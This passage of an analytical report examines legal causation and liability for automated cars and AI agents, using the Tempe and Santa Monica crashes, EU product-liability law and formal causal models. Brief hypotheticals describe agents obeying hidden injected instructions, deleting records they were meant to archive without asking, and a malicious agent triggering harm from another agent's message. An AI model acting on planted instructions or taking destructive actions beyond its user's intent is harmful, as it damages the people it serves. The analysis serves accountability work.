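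The lending example raises the problem of the two fires if the lender has a second reason to refuse. Suppose the applicant's income was also below the lender's minimum. The lender would have refused anyway, so the false flag fails the but-for test. A provider could try to use the words "in its concrete form" to establish causation, by describing the harm as a refusal on grounds of unreliability. Wright and Puppe reject this technique because it assumes the answer. Anyone who may add details to the description of a harm can make anything a cause. Even the victim's hat would become a cause if the harm were described as an injury to a person wearing that hat. The flag would count as a cause under the NESS test, with no need to redescribe the refusal, as long as the lender actually relied on the flag.

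These weaknesses matter less for a reporting duty than in a lawsuit. A provider must report when a causal link is likely, and the purpose is to warn authorities early, so a few unnecessary reports do little damage. The larger danger is that two systems each fail badly enough to cause the same harm, and neither provider reports it because the other system would have caused it anyway.

The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected one to follow the consultation and apply from 2 August 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU has since delayed a core part of the AI Act through a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. That delay may be one reason for the wait.

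### Proof when nobody outside can see how the system works

An injured person may know which test the court will apply and still be unable to meet it because the company holds the evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, makes the test easier to meet. It expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026, while products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. It is less clear which rules will govern an agent first released in 2025 and updated every few weeks since.

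Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. A better version released later does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Under these rules, Uber's demonstration that newer software would have braked for Herzberg could not alone prove a defect in the old software.

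Claimants who show with enough facts and evidence that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets while allowing their use in the case. Judges can also require a company to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which could matter a great deal when the evidence is several gigabytes of sensor logs.

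The directive then provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
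| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last presumption was clearly written for complex products, but its value depends on the word "likely", which the directive does not define. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption adds nothing in courts that already decide civil cases on that standard. It would help more where judges must be convinced that a claim is true. Wright and Puppe say courts usually require such a belief and do not accept a bare statistical probability. Tests showing that an agent follows hidden instructions in 60 per cent of runs might therefore satisfy the presumption in a country where they could not prove the case without it.

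A more basic limit of disclosure is that it covers only evidence the defendant has. A company that recorded its car's predictions and withholds them faces a presumption of defect, but one that never recorded them has nothing to disclose. The claimant could still argue that the missing record makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant could also argue that the company broke a mandatory logging rule, but would have to persuade the court that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

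Nor does the directive cover every loss. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money that the agent loses. The patient in the Commission's medical example could use the presumptions, while the applicant refused a loan generally could not. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that they never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may exclude some harm done during development. Recent incidents have made responsibility for testing part of the European debate, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

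Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Five days before that deadline, the Austrian government had not introduced a bill in parliament, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people whom the first directive leaves out. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025), and it formally withdrew it on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). People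 with fault-based claims therefore still depend on national rules of evidence. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the proposal (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026).

### Does strict liability remove the need to explain the system?

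If manufacturers must pay whether or not they were careless, courts might seem to have little reason to study neural networks. In the October debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home. Stanciuc reports that she said the manufacturer is liable for such a charger. The charger's owner doesn't have to explain its circuitry, and by extension the comparison suggests that a claimant should only have to show what the AI system did and what harm followed.

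The argument holds for fault. Under strict liability, a claimant in a case like Tempe would not need the personnel files and interviews that the NTSB used to assess Uber's safety culture. The argument also holds for some defects. If a parked automated car accelerates into a wall, it has obviously malfunctioned, and the court can presume a defect without knowing which component failed.

The comparison fails when a safe product can be involved in the same outward event. Chargers should never explode, but a safe automated car may hit someone who steps out from behind a van too late for any driver to stop. An agent that deletes a folder may have malfunctioned or followed its user's instruction. In cases like these, the claimant still has to prove a defect and a causal link, and needs evidence beyond the harm itself to do so.

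A claimant can often prove causation with evidence of how a system behaved, without explaining its inner workings. For the car, a claimant could show when the pedestrian became visible, how far away the car was, and how soon a reasonably safe vehicle would have braked. This requires a good reconstruction of the incident, but not an explanation of why a network labelled a person as a bicycle. For the agent, the claimant would need evidence of the instructions it received and the actions it took.

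The system's inner workings matter again when the manufacturer responds. It can rebut a presumption by showing, for example, that the car braked as designed and that no safe design could have avoided the collision. Unless national law excludes the defence, it can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Both arguments may require detailed evidence about the system, and the manufacturer is usually the party able to produce it. But the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a defect left an agent open to hidden instructions, its manufacturer must compensate the injured person in full, even though someone else planted the instructions.

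## How can an investigator show what would have happened otherwise?

A manufacturer that argues no safe design could have avoided a collision is making a claim about a drive that never took place, and so is a claimant who says the harm would not have happened without a defect. Both sides have to work from records of what did happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a formal method for this, based on structural causal models.

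A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each variable that depends on others has its own equation. Some influences, such as the grip of the road or the moment a child decides to run, come from outside the equations. Investigators can rarely observe these hidden conditions directly. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) work out what would have happened if a variable X had been different by deleting the equation that normally sets X, giving X the chosen value and solving the remaining equations.

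Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps: infer the hidden conditions from what happened, change one thing, and recompute what follows. The first step makes the answer specific to one event. A counterfactual about a car crash, for example, has to use the condition of the road at the time, whereas a forecast of how a car will brake can assume a typical road.

### The three steps applied to a collision in Santa Monica

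At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph at contact.

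The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. Would the car have hit her if it had still been travelling at 15 mph? One equation for braking gives a rough answer:

v² = u² − 2ad

Here u is the speed when braking begins, v the speed at contact, a the rate of braking and d the distance the car covers while braking. Waymo's post gives neither a nor d, but the first step requires only their product. 2ad must have been at least 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. The second step sets u to 15. In the third step, 15² is 225, which is less than 253, so the car would have stopped before it reached her.

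This assumes that the car was in the same place when she came into view, that it braked equally hard after the same delay, and that the braking was constant. The first assumption needs the most care. A car that had kept to 15 mph all the way from the corner would have been further back when she ran out, and she might have crossed before it arrived. "At 15 mph" can therefore mean at least two alternatives. Both avoid the collision here, but they could lead to different outcomes in other cases, so the investigator has to specify when the change in speed begins.

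| Step | What the investigator needs | Often missing after a crash | Often missing after an agent incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the hidden conditions | Records detailed enough to narrow them down | Road grip, what other people could see | The model's full input, its sampling settings, the state of accounts and web pages |
| Change one thing | A precise alternative and a starting time | Evidence of when the unsafe behaviour began | A way to replace one instruction or component without disturbing the others |
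| Recompute | Rules that still hold in the altered case | How other road users would have reacted | The original model version, and the outside world as it was |

### Simulating a crash and replaying an agent

One equation cannot cover a car that also has to detect the child, predict her path and choose a response, so engineers run the car's software in a simulator. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that combines a model of the car's motion with the same perception, prediction and planning software that runs on the road. The simulator supplies that software with recorded or synthetic sensor data, and engineers can alter the positions and speeds of other road users. By contrast, Volvo assumed perfect sensors in its simulation of the Tempe crash.

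Waymo tested its simulator in two ways. Engineers ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, because messages between software modules can arrive in a different order each time. The scores for groups of scenarios changed little, with 95 per cent of the changes within 1.5 per cent for collisions and 0.6 per cent for serious injuries. Before each launch of driverless service, engineers also recreated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. They required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track.

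These checks are better suited to deciding whether to release software than to investigating one crash, because a group's score can stay steady while a single close scenario switches between a hit and a miss. Requiring the simulator to err towards collisions is sensible before a launch. As a result, though, a simulation in which an improved car still hits the pedestrian is weak evidence that the crash was unavoidable. A simulated miss is stronger evidence that it was avoidable. The simulator also gives every software module a slow running time, taken from the slowest 5 per cent in the field. An investigator should replace these times with the actual delays in the car's log.

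For an AI agent, the counterpart is replay, which means running the system again from a recorded state, either unchanged or with one thing altered. Running the language model recomputes its output, so nobody has to write equations for it, but restoring everything else to its recorded state is difficult.

Chance is one obstacle because language models often choose their words partly at random, so a single replay produces only one of many possible runs. Recording the random numbers helps an investigator reproduce the original run, but changing an instruction shifts the probability of each possible word, so the same random number may then select a different one. When using probabilities to guide action, Tian and Pearl treat hidden conditions as fixed but unknown. They consider this reasonable for physical devices and patients' bodies, but not for quantum systems, whose randomness is intrinsic.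 An agent that draws new random numbers in every run is closer to the quantum case. Investigators can still replay it many times and report how often harm follows.

The model may also have changed. Providers update and retire models, sometimes within months, and a replay on the successor only shows how the successor behaves. The old model may have been prone to misread the original instruction even if the new one handles it safely. A replay on the original model can also mislead if the scaffolding, the software around the model, has changed, because different software may give the model a shorter history or different tools.

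The outside world is the hardest part to restore in a replay. A vehicle crash lasts seconds, and physics governs most of what follows from a change in braking, but an agent may work for hours through websites, email and other people's accounts. Investigators can give the agent the recorded tool results only as long as it makes the same calls. If the corrected instruction leads it to ask the customer a new question, there is no recorded reply. The investigator then has to invent one or simulate the customer, and the outcome partly reflects that invention. Replay is most convincing when the harm comes a few steps after the change and investigators can run copies of all the systems involved.

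The investigator should first replay the incident unchanged. If the original setup causes no harm in 20 attempts, the restored state may lack something important, or the harm may have been rare, since zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. Either way, the investigator has little to compare a corrected version against.

The point where the replay starts also matters. Suppose the agent read a faulty instruction at the outset and did the damage at step 30. If the investigator keeps the first 29 steps and corrects the instruction only then, the agent still has a plan that it formed under the faulty instruction. The replay should start where the instruction first entered the run and keep only what the instruction could not have affected, such as the user's request and the contents of the mailbox.

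### From replay counts to a probability

In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes a customer's records after its operator gives it a badly worded instruction. In replays, it deletes the records 18 times out of 20 with the original instruction and 3 times out of 20 with a corrected one. The court wants to know whether the correction would have prevented this particular deletion. This but-for test can be expressed as a number that Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred.

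An investigator cannot calculate that number exactly from the counts, because each run takes place under only one instruction. But every run belongs to one of four groups, defined by what would happen under each instruction. The letters stand for each group's share of all runs.

| | Harm with corrected instruction | No harm with corrected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm with original instruction** | a | b |
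| **No harm with original instruction** | c | d |

The replays give a + b = 0.90 and a + c = 0.15, and the four shares add up to 1. The incident belongs to the top row because the agent had the original instruction and the harm occurred. The probability of necessity is therefore b divided by 0.90.

Because a + c is 0.15, a is at most 0.15, so b is at least 0.75. The 90 per cent and 15 per cent add up to 105 per cent, so they must overlap by at least 5 per cent. This makes a at least 0.05 and b at most 0.85. Dividing both limits on b by 0.90 puts the probability of necessity between 0.83 and 0.94.

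The lower figure would be exact if the corrected instruction could never cause a deletion that the original would have avoided, because c would then be zero. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is often reasonable for a poison, which seldom prevents a death, but it is doubtful for an agent, because a longer and more careful instruction can occasionally lead a model to make an error it would have avoided with the shorter one.

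Both bounds also depend on exogeneity, which here means that the choice of instruction is independent of other causes of the harm. This holds among the replays, because the investigator chooses the instruction in each one, but it may not hold for the incident itself. For example, the operator may have written the instruction in a hurry during an outage that also gave the agent out-of-date records. If the replays use up-to-date records, they leave out a cause that accompanied the bad instruction, and the true probability of necessity could be well below 0.83.

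Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit in which averages mislead in the opposite direction. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. A crude calculation from these rates gives only a 12.5 per cent chance that the drug was necessary for a given death. But among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial shows that 1.4 per cent of all patients would die without the drug. The non-users who died make up 1.4 per cent of the second group (28 of 2,000), so they account for everyone in it who would have died without the drug. Both users who died would therefore have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the figures are contrived, but the method could help in investigating agents. A company's logs of ordinary runs may show which instructions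 tend to occur in which circumstances, information that replays alone cannot supply.

So far the calculation has treated 18 of 20 and 3 of 20 as exact rates of harm. With only 20 runs of each instruction, the true rate could plausibly lie between 68 and 99 per cent for the original instruction and between 3 and 38 per cent for the corrected one (95 per cent confidence intervals). The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/R, where R is the original instruction's rate divided by the corrected one's, which is 6 for the observed rates. A standard approximation puts R between 2.1 and 17, so the lower bound could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.94. A more cautious calculation might use the least favourable rates, 68 and 38 per cent, which give a lower bound of about 0.45.

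"More probable than not" means a probability above 0.5. The evidence narrowly passes on the standard calculation and fails on the cautious one. With 100 replays of each instruction and the same rates, the standard calculation would give a lower bound of at least 0.73. Replays usually cost little compared with a lawsuit, so an expert who stops at 20 should have to explain why.

Courts have often treated an R above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, according to Tian and Pearl. Without confounding, an R above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 0.5, but a lower R does not prove that the probability is 0.5 or less. If the corrected instruction had led to harm in 10 of 20 replays, R would be 1.8 and the probability of necessity would be between 0.44 and 0.56, so it could fall on either side of 0.5. In courts that do not accept a statistical probability alone, even 0.94 may not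 be enough without other evidence about the incident.

### Compared with what?

The same 18 harmful replays can be compared with alternatives other than the corrected instruction. If the company had not used an agent and nobody had done the task by hand, no records would have been deleted, so the probability of necessity would be 1. If a clerk would have done the task instead, and clerks given the original wording made the same mistake in 12 of 20 trials, the bounds on that probability would fall to 0.33 and 0.44, so using the agent instead of a clerk probably made no difference.

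Wright and Puppe recommend that a court imagine the same conduct without its wrongful aspect. Under that approach, if a company had no permission to give an agent access to the records, the alternative is a world without the agent. If the complaint is about a defect, the alternative is the same product without the defect. A careful human is the natural comparison when the law or the company's own safety case uses human performance as the benchmark. However, comparing a product with a human can make it look better than comparing it with a rival design would. A car that outperforms a human driver may still have hit someone whom an easily available software change would have saved.

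For the Santa Monica collision, Waymo compared its car with a human driver. It said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, and it presented the difference in impact speed as a safety benefit of its system. The company's post doesn't name the model or show the calculation. The model is most likely NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict and which Waymo uses as a benchmark for its cars.

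NIEON has one part that models when the driver responds and another that models what the driver does. Timing is difficult to model because real traffic often provides no clear moment from which to measure the response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that the approach behind the model starts timing when surprising evidence first appears and treats the response as the result of that evidence building up. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who were watching the road, and the drivers responded faster when the surprise developed faster. Raising or lowering the line makes the model driver slower or quicker, much like choosing a different percentile of the population. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo uses a quicker driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

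To choose a manoeuvre, the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever has the best outcome. A real driver has to choose before knowing the outcome. Kusano and colleagues also acknowledge that no population of human drivers performs at NIEON's level, because everybody looks away from the road sometimes. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. If Waymo did use NIEON, its car outperformed a demanding benchmark for emergency reactions.

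The 14 mph figure is nevertheless sensitive to small changes in the model driver's response time. Suppose the model driver also approached at 17 mph and only braked, and that both braked at 0.8 g, a reasonable rate on a dry road. The model driver would then have hit the girl at 14 mph rather than 6 because it braked about 0.27 seconds later than the car did. Braking a tenth of a second sooner or later would change its impact speed by about 2 mph. To check the claim, an outsider would need the response time that Waymo chose and the car's position when the girl came into view.

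A larger problem is that the comparison covers only the moments after the girl appeared, because NIEON represents a response to a conflict that somebody else has started. A careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. The braking equation gives a rough idea of how much slowing down earlier could matter. Waymo supplied the first two impact speeds in the table, and the other rows are calculated from them, assuming that its model driver approached at 17 mph.

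| Driver and approach speed | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| Waymo's car, 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| Attentive human, 15 mph | At most about 11.5 mph |
| Attentive human, 10 mph | Stops before reaching her |
| Waymo's car, 15 mph | Stops before reaching her |

Waymo's claim could therefore be correct even if a human driving more slowly would have avoided the collision. The table cannot show which approach speed was reasonable. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and many attentive drivers would have considered 17 mph cautious.

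The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, is examining the car's approach to the school as well as its emergency response. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January, says the agency will assess whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the presence of children. The evaluation will also cover the system's intended behaviour in and around school zones, including its adherence to speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The document says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's later account, based on video from the school and the car, says the SUV was waiting in the queue. The difference matters for judging the car's caution, because a line of cars beside a school gives a driver more warning that children may get out.

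*NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, an article on the local news site Santa Monica Next, argues that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments earlier. The published distances do not establish this. Allowing for braking and a short delay before it, the car had roughly 20 feet after the slower zone to go from 15 to 17 mph, which takes only gentle acceleration of about 0.1 g. The speed log would show whether the car exceeded 15 mph inside the zone.

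Neither federal investigation appears to have produced a final finding by early December 2026. The NTSB says that it has not yet determined the probable cause and that its preliminary information may change, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the collision as an ongoing case. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its simulations, its view of the causes, and video synchronised with the paths that the system planned and predicted. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these requests but appears to withhold the answers, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure.

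## Who is responsible when several parties could have prevented the harm?

In Tempe, both Uber and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could probably have prevented Elaine Herzberg's death, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

Sheila Polk, the county attorney in Yavapai County, Arizona, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a letter dated 4 March 2019, as WAMC (2019) reported. Her office had the case because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). Polk returned the case to Maricopa County. Smart Cities Dive reported that she doubted the accuracy of the crash video and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB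 adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019).

Vasquez was later charged with negligent homicide, but on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). In Arizona, negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, whereas endangerment requires only that she recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The plea therefore did not establish whether her inattention caused Herzberg's death, and no jury compared her part in it with Uber's.

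No trial tested her defence either. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the television programme played, Fox News reported. If she was reading messages on a phone, investigators could not confirm or refute her account from the car's tablet log, though they might have been able to from the messaging service's records.

### Was the operator the right person to name?

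Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its choice of probable cause. He objects that the board blamed automation complacency and then named the person whose vigilance had failed. Green, who has worked as an expert witness, suspects that the board chose the failure closest in time to the crash. That rule would also select the software's failure and Herzberg's decision to cross, yet the board named neither as the probable cause. Green would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. He names Uber, which had ample time to design its tests, and Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in the traffic.

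Green also claims that Vasquez's looking away made no difference, because very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. The evidence for this is weaker. An operator who noticed Herzberg as the car entered the straight could have taken about 2.7 seconds to react and still stopped in time, based on the distances the NTSB measured. Green cites research suggesting that people may need up to seven seconds to take over from automation, but that figure is for people responding to a request to take over, and the NTSB was considering an operator who was already watching the road. His argument is better evidence that Uber put Vasquez in a position where she was likely to fail than that her failure had no effect.

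The NTSB report does not define probable cause or explain why one failure ranks above another, so readers have to infer the reasons from its analysis. Monitoring the road was the operator's primary task, Uber relied on her to intervene in an emergency, and the board found that she would probably have had time to do so. The board described her longest look at the phone as deliberate, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added in a concurring statement that she knew of the ban on phone use. These facts distinguish her from an operator whose mind had wandered. However, they better support calling her conduct wrongful, a judgment the board says it does not make, than calling it more of a cause than Uber's conduct.

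The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely Uber's safety culture (IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019)). It is odd that the board then named one of these symptoms as the probable cause.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Vasquez fits this description only in part. She could have steered or braked, but she did not decide how many people sat in the car, whether anyone checked the cabin video, or when the software would alert her.

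### A formal definition of cause

The Tempe case is difficult partly because several failures were causes at once. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" (the cause of one particular event) that covers such cases. It uses the structural causal models described earlier and lets an investigator change some of the other facts before applying the but-for test.

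In the notation below, X = x is the suspected cause, φ is the outcome and x′ is some other value of X. The arrow means "set to" and ¬ means "not". X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, W, and a set of values for them, w, such that:
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W at those values, changing X prevents the outcome.
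   - (b) [X ← x, W ← w] φ. With W at those values and X unchanged, the outcome still happens, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
3. X includes nothing unnecessary. This stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

If W is empty, condition 2(a) is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause qualifies. The definition also covers the two fires that merge and burn down a house. If W is the second fire and we suppose it never started, the house burns with the first fire and survives without it, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause by the same reasoning.

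Condition 2(b) matters when the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. It rules out the second fire as a cause, even though that fire would have burned the house down if the first had never started. In reality, the second fire never reached a standing house. If that fact is restored while the first fire remains absent, the house survives, so the second fire fails the test.

A causal model can identify which of two fires destroyed a house only if it has a variable for whether each fire reached the house while it was still standing. Without one, both fires count as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the world. An investigator therefore needs a record of the intermediate event that settles which party caused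 the harm. If two agents each send a command to delete the same file, an investigator with only a log of the commands would have to count both agents as causes. The database's log could show which command arrived while the file still existed.

The definition has changed since 2001. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it so that an investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. But-for causes count as causes under every version. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and asks only that it be useful.

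### Degrees of responsibility

On this definition something either is a cause or isn't, which treats a decisive vote and a superfluous one alike. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore proposed a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The paper's example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes and the loser 5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before a single vote became decisive, so k is 5.

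| Result | k | Score of each voter for the winner | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1 5/6 |

Each score measures how close one voter came to being decisive. The scores are not shares, because they don't add up to 1, as the last column shows.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern is more cautious, calling it "admittedly a naive definition". He cites later evidence that people also consider how many ways a vote could become decisive, and warns that legal uses may need something else.

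### Three safeguards that fail together

Suppose an employee tells an agent to "clear out" old customer accounts, meaning to archive them, and the agent deletes them. The agent could have asked what the employee meant. The company that deployed the agent had turned off manager approval for large changes. Another company's database tool accepted the mass deletion without requiring confirmation. Any one of these safeguards would have saved the records.

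Each failure is therefore a but-for cause with k = 0 and scores 1. The scores correctly mark all three failures as decisive but give no basis for dividing the loss among them. Halpern mentions a variant in which the score halves with each change needed, but it also gives 1 when no change is needed.

Dividing each score by the total would give each party a third. These shares depend on how the investigator counts failures, although they look like measurements. Suppose the deployer had also ignored a warning that would have led it to stop the agent in time. There would then be four failures with a score of 1, two of them the deployer's, and the deployer's share would rise to a half. If the investigator treated those two as one failure of supervision, the deployer's share would return to a third.

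If any one of the three failures had been enough to cause the loss, each would score 1/3, because it would be decisive only if the other two were absent. The scores add up to 1, but, awkwardly, a company that would have scored 1 if it alone had failed scores 1/3 because two others were careless as well. No party could have prevented the harm by itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls such a case a "responsibility gap", in which the outcome breaks a rule but no individual is responsible by the counterfactual test.

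A jury in a comparative-fault case has to assign each party a percentage of responsibility, as the jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment lists factors for assigning these shares, including the strength of the causal connection and the nature of each party's risky conduct, such as any awareness of the risk or indifference to it. Three parties whose failures were equally decisive, each with a score of 1, could therefore receive very unequal shares.

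### What a share of the blame depends on

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) separates causation from fault in a system for auditing teams of agents. The agents sign every message, and the software grades each party's responsibility with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure. Du and Chen say that these grades are not shares of responsibility, and they report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as in a negligence case.

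In one attack they describe, a malicious agent issues a harmful command only if it sees a message from another agent, and otherwise behaves properly. The other agent's message may be innocent, but the harm would not have happened without it, so its sender scores 1. Anyone who treated the score as a measure of blame would blame an agent that had followed every rule.

People set the duties, and the verdict depends heavily on which duties they set. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They also had a team of language models work on mathematics problems. In 138 of the team's 145 failures, they counted both the agent that made the error and the agent responsible for combining the answers as joint causes. The combining agent appears so often because the researchers had given it a duty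 that, if met, would have prevented most of the failures. The count could have been very different if they had assigned the duties differently.

Knowledge can matter more than causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define a party's "degree of blame" as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

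The same calculation applies to the deployer that switched off the approval step. Suppose the deployer planned to run the agent 200 times, the model misreads such instructions in 2 per cent of runs, and a manager would have caught every mistake. If the tool does not ask for confirmation, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. But if the deployer was 95 per cent sure that the tool would ask, its degree of blame is only 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.05. If it was plainly stated in the tool's manual that the tool would not ask, and the deployer should have read it, the figure becomes 0.98, even though the deletion and its log are the same in both cases.

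Chockler and Halpern recognise that a court may care about what a party should have known as well as what it did know. Their formula works with either, but it does not determine which a court should use.

Control is a separate question. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two approaches to it. The first requires that a party chose freely and actually knew the facts. The second, based on negligence, requires that a party caused the damage and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence. The second suits companies better, since a developer rarely knows about a particular run, but it reduces control to causation. It would treat an operator who had no realistic chance to intervene much the same as one who chose not to. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that responsibility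 may also depend on what each agent was able to do.

It can be hard even to say who had control. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that federal regulators traditionally oversee vehicles while states oversee drivers. This division works badly for a test car whose computer and operator may share control.

The party most at fault may be unable to pay. Some courts can make one liable party pay all the damages and leave it to recover the others' shares from them, so an injured person will often pursue the wealthiest defendant. This choice of defendant affects who bears the loss but is not evidence of who caused the harm.

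| Question | What the system's logs may show | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did this failure contribute to the harm? | The order of events, the commands and their results | Tests of how a missing safeguard would have worked |
| Did the party breach a duty? | Whether it departed from a stated rule | Statutes, contracts and normal practice, which establish the rule |
| What did it know? | Warnings that the system displayed | Emails, test results, complaints, manuals, training records |
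| What could it control? | Permissions and settings at the time | Who could change them, and with what staff, time and authority |
| Can it pay? | Nothing | Accounts, insurance, indemnity clauses |

Agent incidents are likely to need more of this outside evidence than the Tempe crash did, because the parties often work for different companies.

### Developer, deployer, tool owner and user

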